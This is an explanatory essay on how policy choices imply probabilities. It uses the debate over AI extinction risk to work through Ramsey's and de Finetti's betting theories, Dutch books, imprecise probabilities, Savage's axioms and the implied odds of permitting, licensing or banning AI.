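# Why refusing to state a probability still commits one to implicit odds

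## What does it mean to say that every policy choice implies odds?

People often make decisions without knowing how things will turn out or saying how likely they think each outcome is. A family that declines flood insurance may have no probability of a flood in mind, but the decision makes sense only if a flood is unlikely enough, given the price of the insurance and the damage a flood would do. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the decade after, built theories of probability on this link between choice and belief. Many who follow them conclude that a person who refuses to state a probability still acts as though they had one.

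AI policy is an awkward test of that conclusion. Governments have to permit, restrict or stop the development of systems that some researchers think could kill everyone, and there are no past cases from which to compute the chance. Several prominent writers consider the chance unknowable, or too poorly known to use, but still recommend a policy.

### The dispute over AI

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of what the press would do, and that forecasts of AI beyond the short term deserve no more trust, whoever makes them. He recommended "radical agnosticism", by which he meant that every specific scenario, including the fatal ones, is pretty unlikely. He anticipated the objection that you wouldn't board a plane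 if you had no idea whether it could land, and replied that staying on the ground is not an option. Americans have lived through a long calm, he argued, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical change in technology, and that calm is ending whatever they do about AI. Since society has to leave it anyway, it should at least get something in return, so "we should take the plunge".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, the outcome would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring. History doesn't supply a neutral starting figure either. One can say that a hundred major inventions have come and gone without killing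 humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%, or that each more intelligent successor species in the human line wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander put his own figure for extinction from AI at 33% and asked what number Cowen had in mind when he called the danger a "distant possibility".

The charge fits one part of Cowen's essay better than the other. Going from "every scenario is hard to foresee" to "every scenario is unlikely" is a mistake, since one of the scenarios will happen and may have been likely all along. The argument about the plane is different because it concerns the drawbacks of the alternatives, but it needs forecasts. Cowen expected immense benefits from AI, thought that waiting would produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), and ruled out international cooperation. His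 argument depends mostly on these fairly confident views about the future, on which he had just recommended agnosticism. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, also starts from uncertain costs and benefits but favors regulating now because regulation has the least bad worst case, so ignorance alone can hardly support both policies.

Cowen has since relied less on agnosticism and more on the claim that nobody can hold the technology back. In a 2026 column, he reported that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he replied "Not much". An earlier column in The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (March 2026), warned that America's enemies would not slow down even if the US government did. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that Cowen has also been challenging people who worry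 about AI to make predictions an investor could use. The challenge assumes that someone who believes in a high chance of disaster should choose differently because of it, which is the idea behind implied odds. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly bullish, along the lines of "buy Nvidia".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They argue that existing estimates of the probability of extinction from AI lack any support that a government could show to a sceptical public, though they don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. An insurer can point to past accidents, and an astronomer can combine thousands of observed small impacts with physics to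 estimate the risk from a large asteroid. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither kind of evidence, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ wildly. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with training and a strong record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. The experts' upper quartile was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

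Narayanan and Kapoor argued that track records cannot settle who is right. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to detect this. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

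Aryeh Englander replied in the comments of the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed. He also asked whether a good policy, if it should help when the risk is negligible, should also help when the risk is high. He added that he did not infer the opposite policy either. Another commenter on AI as Normal Technology made the more general point that where preparing for one future makes another worse, any ordering of priorities "will reflect a decision about likelihood".

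Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. A liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the strength of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions must justify the estimate behind them. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, but the default still carries risk. A burden of proof determines what happens while the proof is missing, and if AI is dangerous, the damage occurs during that period. They also wrote that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society, and that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimism, which puts their threshold for techno-optimism near 0.015%. They never state a credence of their own, but they plainly have views about which probabilities would call for which policies.

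*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, restates their position. It calls cost-benefit analysis based on probabilities unviable and urges policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions prove wrong. Many of the policies it lists meet that standard, including whistleblower protection and early-warning systems, but one group does not. It advises governments to pursue, cautiously and for now, open model releases and competition among developers, while granting that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That is good advice only if such an AI is sufficiently unlikely. Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but asks for a stronger justification the more a measure restricts people, again without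 giving a figure.

Alexander has moved a little towards their doubts about forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he described asking two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a verified treaty to slow AI, a project on which his own movement was spending heavily. The systems returned 1% and 2.2%. He did not give up on the treaty, and supposed that such systems were not good at this kind of question.

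### Credence, odds and expected loss

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *Odds* express the same belief as a ratio, so a credence of *p* is odds of *p* to 1 − *p* in favour. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, and Alexander's 33% is odds of roughly 1 to 2. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that supposedly no numerical probability can measure. Cowen's "radical uncertainty" is close to this idea. Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker claim, since they accept that well-founded estimates of AI risk could in theory exist one day.

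The *expected loss* of an option is the loss in each possible case, multiplied by the probability of that case and summed over all cases. Suppose a government can permit advanced AI without special rules, license it under conditions, or ban it. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units, and cover everything the government cares about, including forgone benefits.

| Option | Loss if AI proves benign | Loss if AI proves dangerous |
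|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 100 |
| License | 4 | 36 |
| Ban | 20 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability that AI proves dangerous, the expected loss of each option is (1 − *p*) times the first figure plus *p* times the second. At *p* = 0.1, the expected loss is 10 for Permit, 7.2 for License and 20 for Ban, so a government that wants the lowest expected loss should choose License.

The table simplifies a good deal by treating "dangerous" as a fact about the technology that government cannot change, so policy affects only the size of the loss. Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, doubted that anyone can separate the danger of AI from what people do about it. An asteroid has a well-defined chance of hitting Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI developers make their systems more controllable as part of making them sell, so it is hard to say what "no intervention" would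 look like.

People also dispute the losses, and much of the disagreement over AI is about them. Cowen's argument that the calm is ending anyway implies that the losses from a ban are larger than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping powerful AI in few hands might make catastrophe worse. Someone who strongly agreed with them might enter 20 and 120 in the bottom row, and would then prefer Permit to Ban in both columns, and so at every probability. We therefore can't infer that an official who rejects a ban thinks danger is unlikely unless we also know what the official thinks a ban would do.

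### Three claims about implied odds

The claim that every choice implies odds may mean any of three things, and people often use arguments for one to support another.

1. Given the stakes, each choice makes sense only under some probabilities and not others. (The *implied-range* claim.)
2. A consistent set of choices behaves as if a single probability guided it. (The *as-if* claim.)
3. The chooser has such a probability, or should state one. (The *stated-credence* claim.)

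The implied-range claim is mostly arithmetic. At *p* = 0.5, Permit has an expected loss of 50 and Ban one of 20, so nobody can accept the table, aim for the lowest expected loss, believe that danger is as likely as not, and still choose Permit. A choice usually implies a range of probabilities, and the range can be wide. License has the lowest expected loss at both 0.1 and 0.25, so an observer learns rather little about a government's credence from its decision to license. Anyone who wants to avoid the implication must dispute the losses or reject expected loss as the way to choose. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these positions are hard to tell apart from outside. When a colleague confidently dismisses AI risk, its author usually cannot tell whether the colleague thinks the risk is negligible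 or thinks that one may ignore a risk that is not negligible.

The as-if claim concerns many choices together. A government might let developers release anything they like, which on its own view of the losses makes sense only if danger is very improbable. It might also spend heavily on precautions worth buying only if danger is likely. Each decision implies a range of probabilities, but the ranges do not overlap, so no single probability fits both. Ramsey, de Finetti and their successors tried to show that choices free of such conflicts do fit a single probability. A ministry could act on that probability without any official thinking about chances. The claim should be judged by whether the conditions of consistency are really demands of reason, and whether actual people and institutions meet them. One of those conditions is that a rational agent can rank any two options or judge them exactly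 equal, which is a demanding requirement for a cabinet.

The stated-credence claim is the strongest of the three, and neither of the others proves it. Whether people have precise degrees of belief is partly a question for psychology, and whether they should announce them depends on what happens once officials start using the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest points apply to this claim. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, a figure that bewildered experts. If readers interpret the same number so differently, publishing it may not inform them much. A minister could accept all of this, have good reasons not to state a probability, and still have chosen a policy that makes sense only if the probability of the danger falls within a certain range.

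### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

Alexander's reply to Cowen includes a rule that the argument from choices does not support. He wrote that if you are totally uncertain about a statement (his example is "are bloxors greeblic?"), you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure must make a specific case for it. This is a version of the principle of indifference, which is to treat possibilities as equally probable when you know of no reason to favour one.

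The problem with indifference is that its answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If we divide the future into "safe" and "catastrophic", indifference gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2. If we instead list "safe", "catastrophe through misuse" and "catastrophe through loss of control", the probability of catastrophe rises to 2/3, even though we have learned nothing new about AI. If we put these probabilities into the loss table, the choice of list can even determine which policy we choose.

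| How someone divides the future | Probability of danger | Permit | License | Ban | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one of them catastrophic | 0.01 | 1 | 4.3 | 20 | Permit |
| Boom, modest gains, stagnation, catastrophe | 0.25 | 25 | 12 | 20 | License |
| Safe, catastrophic | 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | License and Ban tie |
| Safe, misuse, loss of control | 0.67 | 66.7 | 25.3 | 20 | Ban |

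Alexander himself rejects the reasoning in the top row. He suggested that Cowen could be read as saying that death is one possibility among a hundred and so has a 1% chance. He objected that this assumes someone has divided the future into equally specific and equally likely scenarios. He was right, but a list of two scenarios relies on the same assumption.

A person also cannot apply the 50% rule consistently to every unfamiliar statement. Suppose that "safe", "misuse" and "loss of control" are mutually exclusive outcomes, and that a person knows nothing about any of them. Under the rule, each gets a probability of 1/2, for a total of 1.5, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to at most 1. The rule also causes trouble with statements that can be true together. If "bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are both greeblic and mippic" each get 1/2, then the probability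 that bloxors are greeblic but not mippic is zero, so someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to be certain that this is false.

Alexander's own figure for AI is 33%, which he says he reached after a good deal of thought. But his rule makes everyone else start at 50% and argue down, and that starting point comes from a way of listing outcomes. The argument from choices starts instead with something a person does, such as licensing AI when a ban was available, and works back to the probabilities under which that was the better option. It therefore gives no number for someone who has not yet chosen anything.

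## How did Ramsey and de Finetti turn bets into probabilities?

To infer probabilities from choices, we need a way to measure belief by what people do. Ramsey and de Finetti independently found one. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti published his main papers on the subject between 1930 and 1937 and seems not to have read Ramsey until later.

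### Ramsey's measurement of belief

Ramsey wanted to know what it could mean to believe something to degree two-thirds. He proposed that the degree of a belief is how far a person is prepared to act on it. He was writing partly against John Maynard Keynes, who held that many probabilities have no number at all. Ramsey also thought it plainly wrong to define the degree of a belief as the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, such as that the floor will hold.

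Ramsey modelled action as betting, in a broad sense of the word. He wrote that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough. Another of his examples involves no wager. A walker comes to a fork, thinks that one of the roads is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who could tell him. Suppose that reaching the right place instead of the wrong one is worth 10 to him and that avoiding the detour is worth 2. Asking gains him 10 if he had the wrong road and nothing if he had the right one, so the detour is worthwhile only if the chance that he is wrong exceeds 2/10. A walker who doesn't stop to ask is therefore behaving as if he were at least 80% sure. If we move the stranger nearer or further away until the walker would only just bother to ask, his degree of belief that he has the right road is 1 minus a tenth of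 the value he places on avoiding that detour.

But we had to make up the 10 and the 2. Someone who turns down a gamble may doubt the event or may not care much for the prize, and the refusal looks the same either way. Ramsey knew that measuring value in money doesn't solve this, because an extra pound means less to someone who has plenty, and because some people enjoy betting and others hate it. He couldn't measure a person's beliefs without knowing how much they valued the outcomes, which seemed to require knowing their beliefs first.

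Ramsey avoided this circularity with what he called an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to the person. How a coin lands is usually ethically neutral. Suppose Ann would rather have a piano than a bicycle, and we let her choose between a bet that gives her the piano on heads and the bicycle on tails, and a bet that does the reverse. If she thought heads more likely, she would want the piano on heads. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We have then found a belief of degree 1/2 without putting a number on anything she values.

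We can now use the coin to measure Ann's values. We assign the piano a value of 100 and the bicycle 0. If Ann finds a certain watch exactly as good as a coin toss between the two, the watch is worth 50 to her. Something exactly as good as a coin toss between the watch and the bicycle is worth 25. As with a thermometer, we choose the zero and the size of the unit, but Ann's preferences determine how the differences in value compare.

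Once he had these values, Ramsey could measure any other belief. Suppose Ann is indifferent between getting something worth 25 for certain and taking a bet that gives her a piano if the town museum owns a Turner and a bicycle if it doesn't. Then her degree of belief that the museum owns a Turner is 0.25. In general, the degree of belief is the value of the sure thing minus the value of the worse prize, divided by the difference in value between the two prizes. Ramsey argued that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the degrees of belief measured this way obey the laws of probability.

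### De Finetti's ticket and the Dutch book

De Finetti defined probability more directly. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. You name the price, and an opponent then decides whether you buy or sell, so you have a reason not to name a price that is too high or too low. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, similarly define a fair bet as one that the person would take from either side.

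Suppose a woman prices a ticket on an AI catastrophe at 0.60 and a ticket on no catastrophe at 0.50, and that someone would survive the catastrophe to settle the bet. Her opponent sells her both tickets.

| What she buys | Net result if there is a catastrophe | Net result if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on catastrophe, at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on no catastrophe, at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
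| Both | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She has paid 1.10 for a sure 1. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, which a person would accept individually but which together guarantee a loss. She also loses if her prices are too low. At 0.40 and 0.50, her opponent buys both tickets from her for 0.90, and she has to pay out 1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly 1.

The same method covers the other laws of probability. Suppose a catastrophe could come through misuse or through loss of control, but not both. She prices a ticket on the first at 0.10, a ticket on the second at 0.15, and a ticket that pays in either case at 0.30. Her opponent sells her the combined ticket for 0.30 and buys the two separate ones from her for 0.25 in total. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 0.05. Someone who applied Alexander's 50% rule to "safe", "misuse" and "loss of control" would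 lose much more, paying 1.50 for three tickets of which only one can pay out.

De Finetti called prices *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book out of them. Prices are incoherent whenever they break the laws of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out axiom by axiom. Those laws require that no probability be negative, that a certainty have a probability of 1, and that the probability of one or the other of two mutually exclusive events be the sum of their probabilities.

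The threat of a guaranteed loss would be a weak reason to obey the laws of probability if people who obeyed them faced it too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, which says that if a person's prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. If the prices are used as probabilities, each bet has an expected gain of zero, because the price of a ticket equals what it pays on average. Any combination of the bets then also has an expected gain of zero. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists.

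Coherence allows very different probabilities. A person who prices a ticket on extinction from AI at 0.0038, the median superforecaster's figure, is coherent if they price the opposite ticket at 0.9962, and so is Alexander at 0.33 and 0.67. De Finetti was content with this because he did not think there was a true probability in the world for either of them to get right. It will disappoint anyone who hoped that the mathematics would narrow the range of opinion about AI.

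### What if the buying and selling prices differ?

The theorem depends largely on the person quoting a single price for both buying and selling the bet. Suppose a man will buy the ticket on catastrophe only below 0.05 and sell it only above 0.30. At prices in between, he does nothing.

Nobody can make a Dutch book against him. Selling a ticket on catastrophe at 0.30 is equivalent to buying one on no catastrophe at 0.70, since either way he ends up 0.30 ahead if there is no catastrophe and 0.70 behind if there is one. The most he will pay for the two tickets together is therefore just under 0.75, and the pair is worth a sure 1. More generally, every bet he accepts has a positive expected gain at any probability inside his gap, such as 0.20, so no combination of them can lose in every case. Coherence still requires that he not buy at a higher price than he sells. If he bought at anything up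 to 0.30 and sold at anything down to 0.05, an opponent could sell him a ticket at 0.29 and buy it back at 0.06, leaving him with a sure loss of 0.23.

In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith built a theory that allows a person's buying and selling prices for a bet to differ. He called the highest price at which a person will buy a bet on an event the event's *lower probability*, and the lowest price at which they will sell it the *upper probability*. The person may decline to bet at prices between the two. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is the best-known full treatment. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011) that de Finetti's theory is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

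An *imprecise probability* is a state of belief represented by a set or interval of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this state to a committee whose members each have a single probability. For the man with the gap, the members' probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.30. He buys the ticket when every member thinks it is cheap and sells when every member thinks it is expensive.

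De Finetti disliked the idea, and in a 1962 paper he and the American statistician Leonard Savage tried to show that a gap between a person's lower and upper probabilities costs that person money. They imagined a seller with 200 tickets. A hundred pay 100 each if some event occurs, and the other hundred pay 100 each if it doesn't. Each set is priced from 1 to 100. A buyer whose single probability is 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it, for a total of 2,719, and ends up 3,581 ahead if the event occurs and 981 ahead if it doesn't. They supposed that a buyer with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 would buy only the 53 cheapest on the event and the 27 cheapest against it. That buyer ends up 3,491 or 891 ahead, which is 90 less in either case.

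Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that no sensible person with a range of probabilities would compare each ticket separately with buying nothing, as de Finetti and Savage had the buyer do. That method gives the right answer only for someone with a single probability. A buyer with a range should consider all the tickets together and reject any bundle that does worse than some other bundle whatever happens, which rules out the bundle of 53 and 27. The arithmetic seems right to me, but the reply has a consequence that helps de Finetti's case.

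The bundles that pass the test are exactly those that someone with a single probability would buy, even though the buyer may have no such number in mind.

De Finetti's deeper objection was that a gap only reflects what we have failed to find out. If we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can work out a smallest and a largest possible area, but the triangle still has a definite area. He thought a gap in someone's odds likewise meant that the person had not reflected hard enough, or that an observer had not asked enough questions. He had already admitted in 1931 that his theory replaces his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious person who grades beliefs exactly. On the practical side, he worried that vagueness accumulates. If the chance that a doctor comes is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the chance that he cures the patient if he comes is between 0.25 and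 0.40, then the chance of a visit and a cure is between 0.20 and 0.38.

Defenders of imprecise probability answer that even an ideally reflective person might have a range of probabilities when the evidence is thin, and perhaps should. The philosopher Adam Elga has since devised a pair of bets to show that such a person makes a mistake. The Dutch book theorem alone does not settle the matter, because it rules out only prices that contradict each other, and declining to quote a single price is not a contradiction.

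### Savage's preferences among acts

Savage's own theory, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), does not use prices. It only requires a person to prefer some *acts* to others. An act leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world, as each option in the loss table does.

Savage placed several conditions on these preferences. One is *completeness*: for any two acts, the person must either prefer one or judge them exactly equal, and may not answer "I can't compare them." Another is the *sure-thing principle*. Savage illustrated it with a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. More exactly, if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state should play no part in the choice between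 them. Suppose License and Ban would turn out equally badly in a major war. A government's preference between them should then depend only on what happens without a war, and should not change if the outcome in a war gets equally worse for both.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet these conditions and some more technical ones, they fit a single probability for every event and a numerical value for every outcome, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected value. Someone who would rather win a prize if there is a catastrophe than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row is treating catastrophe as more likely than 1 in 1,024. With enough comparisons like this, an observer can close in on the person's probability for catastrophe. That number is unique only if the prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the catastrophe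 occurs, which is a large assumption.

Savage's result, the most exact form of the as-if claim, is that there are numbers that reproduce a person's preferences. People often read too much into this, since he did not show that the person consults those numbers, could report them, or formed the preferences because of them.

Critics find completeness the hardest condition to accept as a requirement of reason. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes being indifferent from being undecided. An indifferent official has concluded that License and Ban are equally good, while an undecided one has reached no conclusion. Economists and psychologists who rely only on observable behaviour reply that both officials will eventually pick something, and that we can count whatever they pick as at least as good as the rest. But if License becomes slightly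 cheaper to administer, the indifferent official should now prefer it, while the undecided one may well remain undecided.

Kaplan went further and argued that completeness is sometimes the wrong ideal, because a person who ranks everything ends up with exact probabilities that the evidence doesn't support. Without completeness, suitable versions of the other conditions typically lead to a set of probabilities, and the person prefers one act to another only when every probability in the set favours it. In a footnote to the 1972 edition of his book, Savage himself called it "tempting" to represent an unsure person by a set of probabilities.

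### Objections to the betting argument

The woman who priced her two tickets at 0.60 and 0.50 can avoid her loss by refusing to trade. She may also never meet an opponent who exploits her prices, or she may meet a foolish one who buys both tickets from her and gives her a sure gain of 0.10. The philosopher Alan Hájek called this last case a "Czech book" and noted that it seems to support incoherence just as well as the Dutch book supports coherence. His solution was to assume that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. Someone with coherent prices of 0.60 and 0.40 will then sell the same two tickets at 0.60 and 0.50 and make the same gain. Incoherent prices therefore bring no special advantage, but they still expose her to a sure loss.

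The woman's valuations are at fault even if she refuses to bet and no one exploits them. Her two tickets together guarantee a payment of 1, which she values at 1.10 when it comes in two pieces and at 1 when it comes whole. Ramsey's remarks suggest this reply to the refusal. If someone broke the laws of probability, he wrote, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". Some philosophers reply instead by imagining a person who has to post prices and take whichever side an opponent picks. That reply is weaker because, although coherence would be wise for such a person, few people are ever in that position.

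The reply assumes that the value of two bets is the sum of their separate values, which is often false for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he could lose his bus fare. De Finetti dealt with this by keeping the stakes small. Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small stakes, which is one reason he first used the coin to measure value. Ramsey's method is sounder in principle, but nobody can buy and sell units of personal value, so the bets become hypothetical.

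A betting price can also differ from a belief. Suppose someone has to price a ticket on a mathematical claim that they know is either provable or refutable, but they don't know which. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes them to a sure loss because the claim's truth is already fixed, but it would be strange to call them unreasonable for being half confident. The offer of a bet may also change beliefs, since a stranger who is eager to sell tickets on a catastrophe may know something the buyer doesn't. De Finetti later favoured a method without an opponent, in which people state a number and receive a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the truth.

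One reply is that betting measures belief but does not define it, and that measurements can be wrong in unusual conditions. This seems a fair defence of Ramsey, but it weakens the stated-credence claim, because a government's choices may then be a poor guide to what its members believe. It does not weaken the implied-range claim, which assumes nothing about anyone's beliefs.

Refusal matters more here than the other objections because it protects the man with the gap between 0.05 and 0.30. If he abstains, he can neither win nor lose. Governments rarely have that option. De Finetti (1933), *On the Probability Concept*, gives a budget as its example of practical reasoning and describes it as a calculation based on conjectures that seem probable to the people who make it. Without those conjectures, he thought, only a useless exercise in arithmetic remains. A finance minister who finds the forecasts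 too uncertain still has to present a budget. Likewise, a parliament can turn down every wager on an AI catastrophe, but if it passes no law, the existing rules remain its policy and developers carry on under them.

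## How much does one choice reveal about a probability?

Suppose a parliament accepts the losses in the table, wants the lowest expected loss and chooses License. Its choice reveals something about *p*, the probability that AI proves dangerous. Permit has an expected loss of 100*p*. License has a loss of 4 if AI is benign and 36 if it is dangerous, so its expected loss is 4 + 32*p*. Ban has a loss of 20 either way.

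Permit and License tie when 100*p* = 4 + 32*p*, which gives *p* = 4/68, or about 5.9%. License and Ban tie when 4 + 32*p* = 20, which gives *p* = 50%. These ties are the boundaries between the options' *implied ranges*, the probabilities at which each option has the lowest expected loss.

| Choice | Implied range |
|---|---|
| Permit | 0% to 5.9% |
| License | 5.9% to 50% |
| Ban | 50% to 100% |

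The ranges are wide enough to hide large disagreements. If we read the tournament's figures for extinction as values of *p*, the median expert at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38% would both vote for Permit, although the expert thinks the danger about eight times as likely. A choice reveals a single number only when the chooser is exactly indifferent, as a legislator at 50% would be between License and Ban. A vote can be tied without any member being indifferent, since half may be at 10% and the other half at 90%.

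### How further choices narrow the range

Suppose the parliament learns that licensing will cost 6 more than it thought, so that License has losses of 10 and 42. Its expected loss is 10 + 32*p*, which is below Permit's only if *p* is above 10/68, or 14.7%, and below Ban's only if *p* is below 10/32, or 31.3%. If the parliament still chooses License, its *p* must lie between those figures. If it switches to Permit, its *p* must lie between 5.9% and 14.7%, and if it switches to Ban, between 31.3% and 50%.

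We can keep raising the cost of licensing in the benign case until the parliament stops choosing License. If it switches to Permit when the cost reaches 8, its *p* is 8/68, or 11.8%. If it switches to Ban at that cost, its *p* is (20 − 8)/32, or 37.5%. Ramsey used this method in his example of the stranger in the fields. The method works only up to a cost of 13.6, because above that License is not the best option at any probability.

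Some pairs of choices fit no single probability. A parliament that chose Permit when licensing cost 4 must have *p* at or below 5.9%, but if the same parliament chose Ban when licensing cost 10, it must have *p* at or above 31.3%. We can see the inconsistency without the arithmetic, because Permit and Ban are as good as before, and only licensing, which the parliament had already rejected, has become worse.

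That verdict assumes the parliament made both choices on the same evidence. If an AI system caused a serious accident between the two votes, *p* may have risen. An election may also have brought in members with different views. Real governments make few decisions about AI under constant conditions, so accusing one of inconsistency requires a lot of supporting detail.

Medical researchers can repeat the question many times. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of decisions about tuberculosis, describes a study in which researchers gave clinicians a series of invented patients with HIV, each with a stated probability of tuberculosis, and asked whether they would test, treat or do neither. From these choices, the researchers inferred the probability at which clinicians start treatment, which was 3.4% for an unstable hospital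 patient and 79.6% for a stable one.

Inferring a probability from a choice can mislead, as figures in the same review show. Calculations from the harms of tuberculosis and of the drugs suggest treating at a probability of about 2% to 3%, but most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. An observer who relied on the calculations would conclude that a doctor who withheld treatment put the probability of tuberculosis below about 3%, when the doctor might put it at 15%.

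### Which choices fit no probability at all?

A single choice can also be inconsistent with every probability. For example, suppose a badly designed license has losses of 12 and 62. Permit has a lower expected loss than this license whenever *p* is below 24%, and Ban does whenever *p* is above 16%. Together those ranges cover every value of *p*, so at least one of the alternatives is always better than the license.

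Permit has a higher loss than the license if AI is dangerous, and Ban has a higher loss if it is benign. But a coin toss between Permit and Ban beats the license in both cases. Its average loss is 10 if AI is benign and 60 if it is dangerous, which is 2 less than the license each time.

This is an instance of a general result. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for every decision procedure there is one that does at least as well in every state of the world and minimises expected loss under some probability distribution. A closely related result in game theory is Pearce's lemma, named after a 1984 paper by David Pearce. When there are finitely many options and states, an option is optimal under at least one probability distribution if no other option, and no lottery over options, beats it in every state.

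With two states, we can prove this on a graph. The horizontal axis shows each option's loss if AI is benign, and the vertical axis shows its loss if AI is dangerous. Permit is at (0, 100), the original License at (4, 36) and Ban at (20, 20). A lottery between two options lies on the straight line joining them, and lotteries over all three fill the triangle. Points lower and further left are better.

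For any *p*, points with equal expected loss lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − *p*)/*p*. In Rougier's version of the proof (*Statistical Decision Theory*, 2017), we start this line at the bottom left and slide it upwards until it touches the triangle. The corner it touches is the best option at that *p*. The line becomes flatter as *p* rises, so that corner changes from Permit to License to Ban. When *p* is 5.9%, the slope is −16 and the line lies along the side from Permit to License. At 50%, the slope is −1 and it lies along the side from License to Ban. The implied range of License is the set of slopes at which the line can touch its corner.

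The lemma goes the other way, from an option to a probability. If nothing in the triangle beats an option in both columns, then the points that would beat it, which are those below it and to its left, all lie outside the triangle. Neither the triangle nor the region of better points has any dents, so we can draw a straight line through the option with the triangle on one side and the better points on the other. This line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the better points. Its slope therefore corresponds to some *p* from 0 to 1, and at that *p* nothing in the triangle has a lower expected loss than the option. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

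The bad license fails because it lies above the line from Permit to Ban. At a benign loss of 12, the dangerous loss on that line is 52, while the license's is 62. A regulator could fix the license by improving its protection enough to bring its dangerous loss below 52.

### Does anyone have to accept the coin toss?

The proof depends on lotteries. Without them, no option beats the bad license, and a parliament might well refuse to settle AI policy by tossing a coin. Once the coin has landed, the country has either Permit or Ban, and each is worse than the license in one of the columns. Permitting AI in half the country and banning it in the other half would not give the same result as the coin toss, because a catastrophe would not stay in the half that permitted AI.

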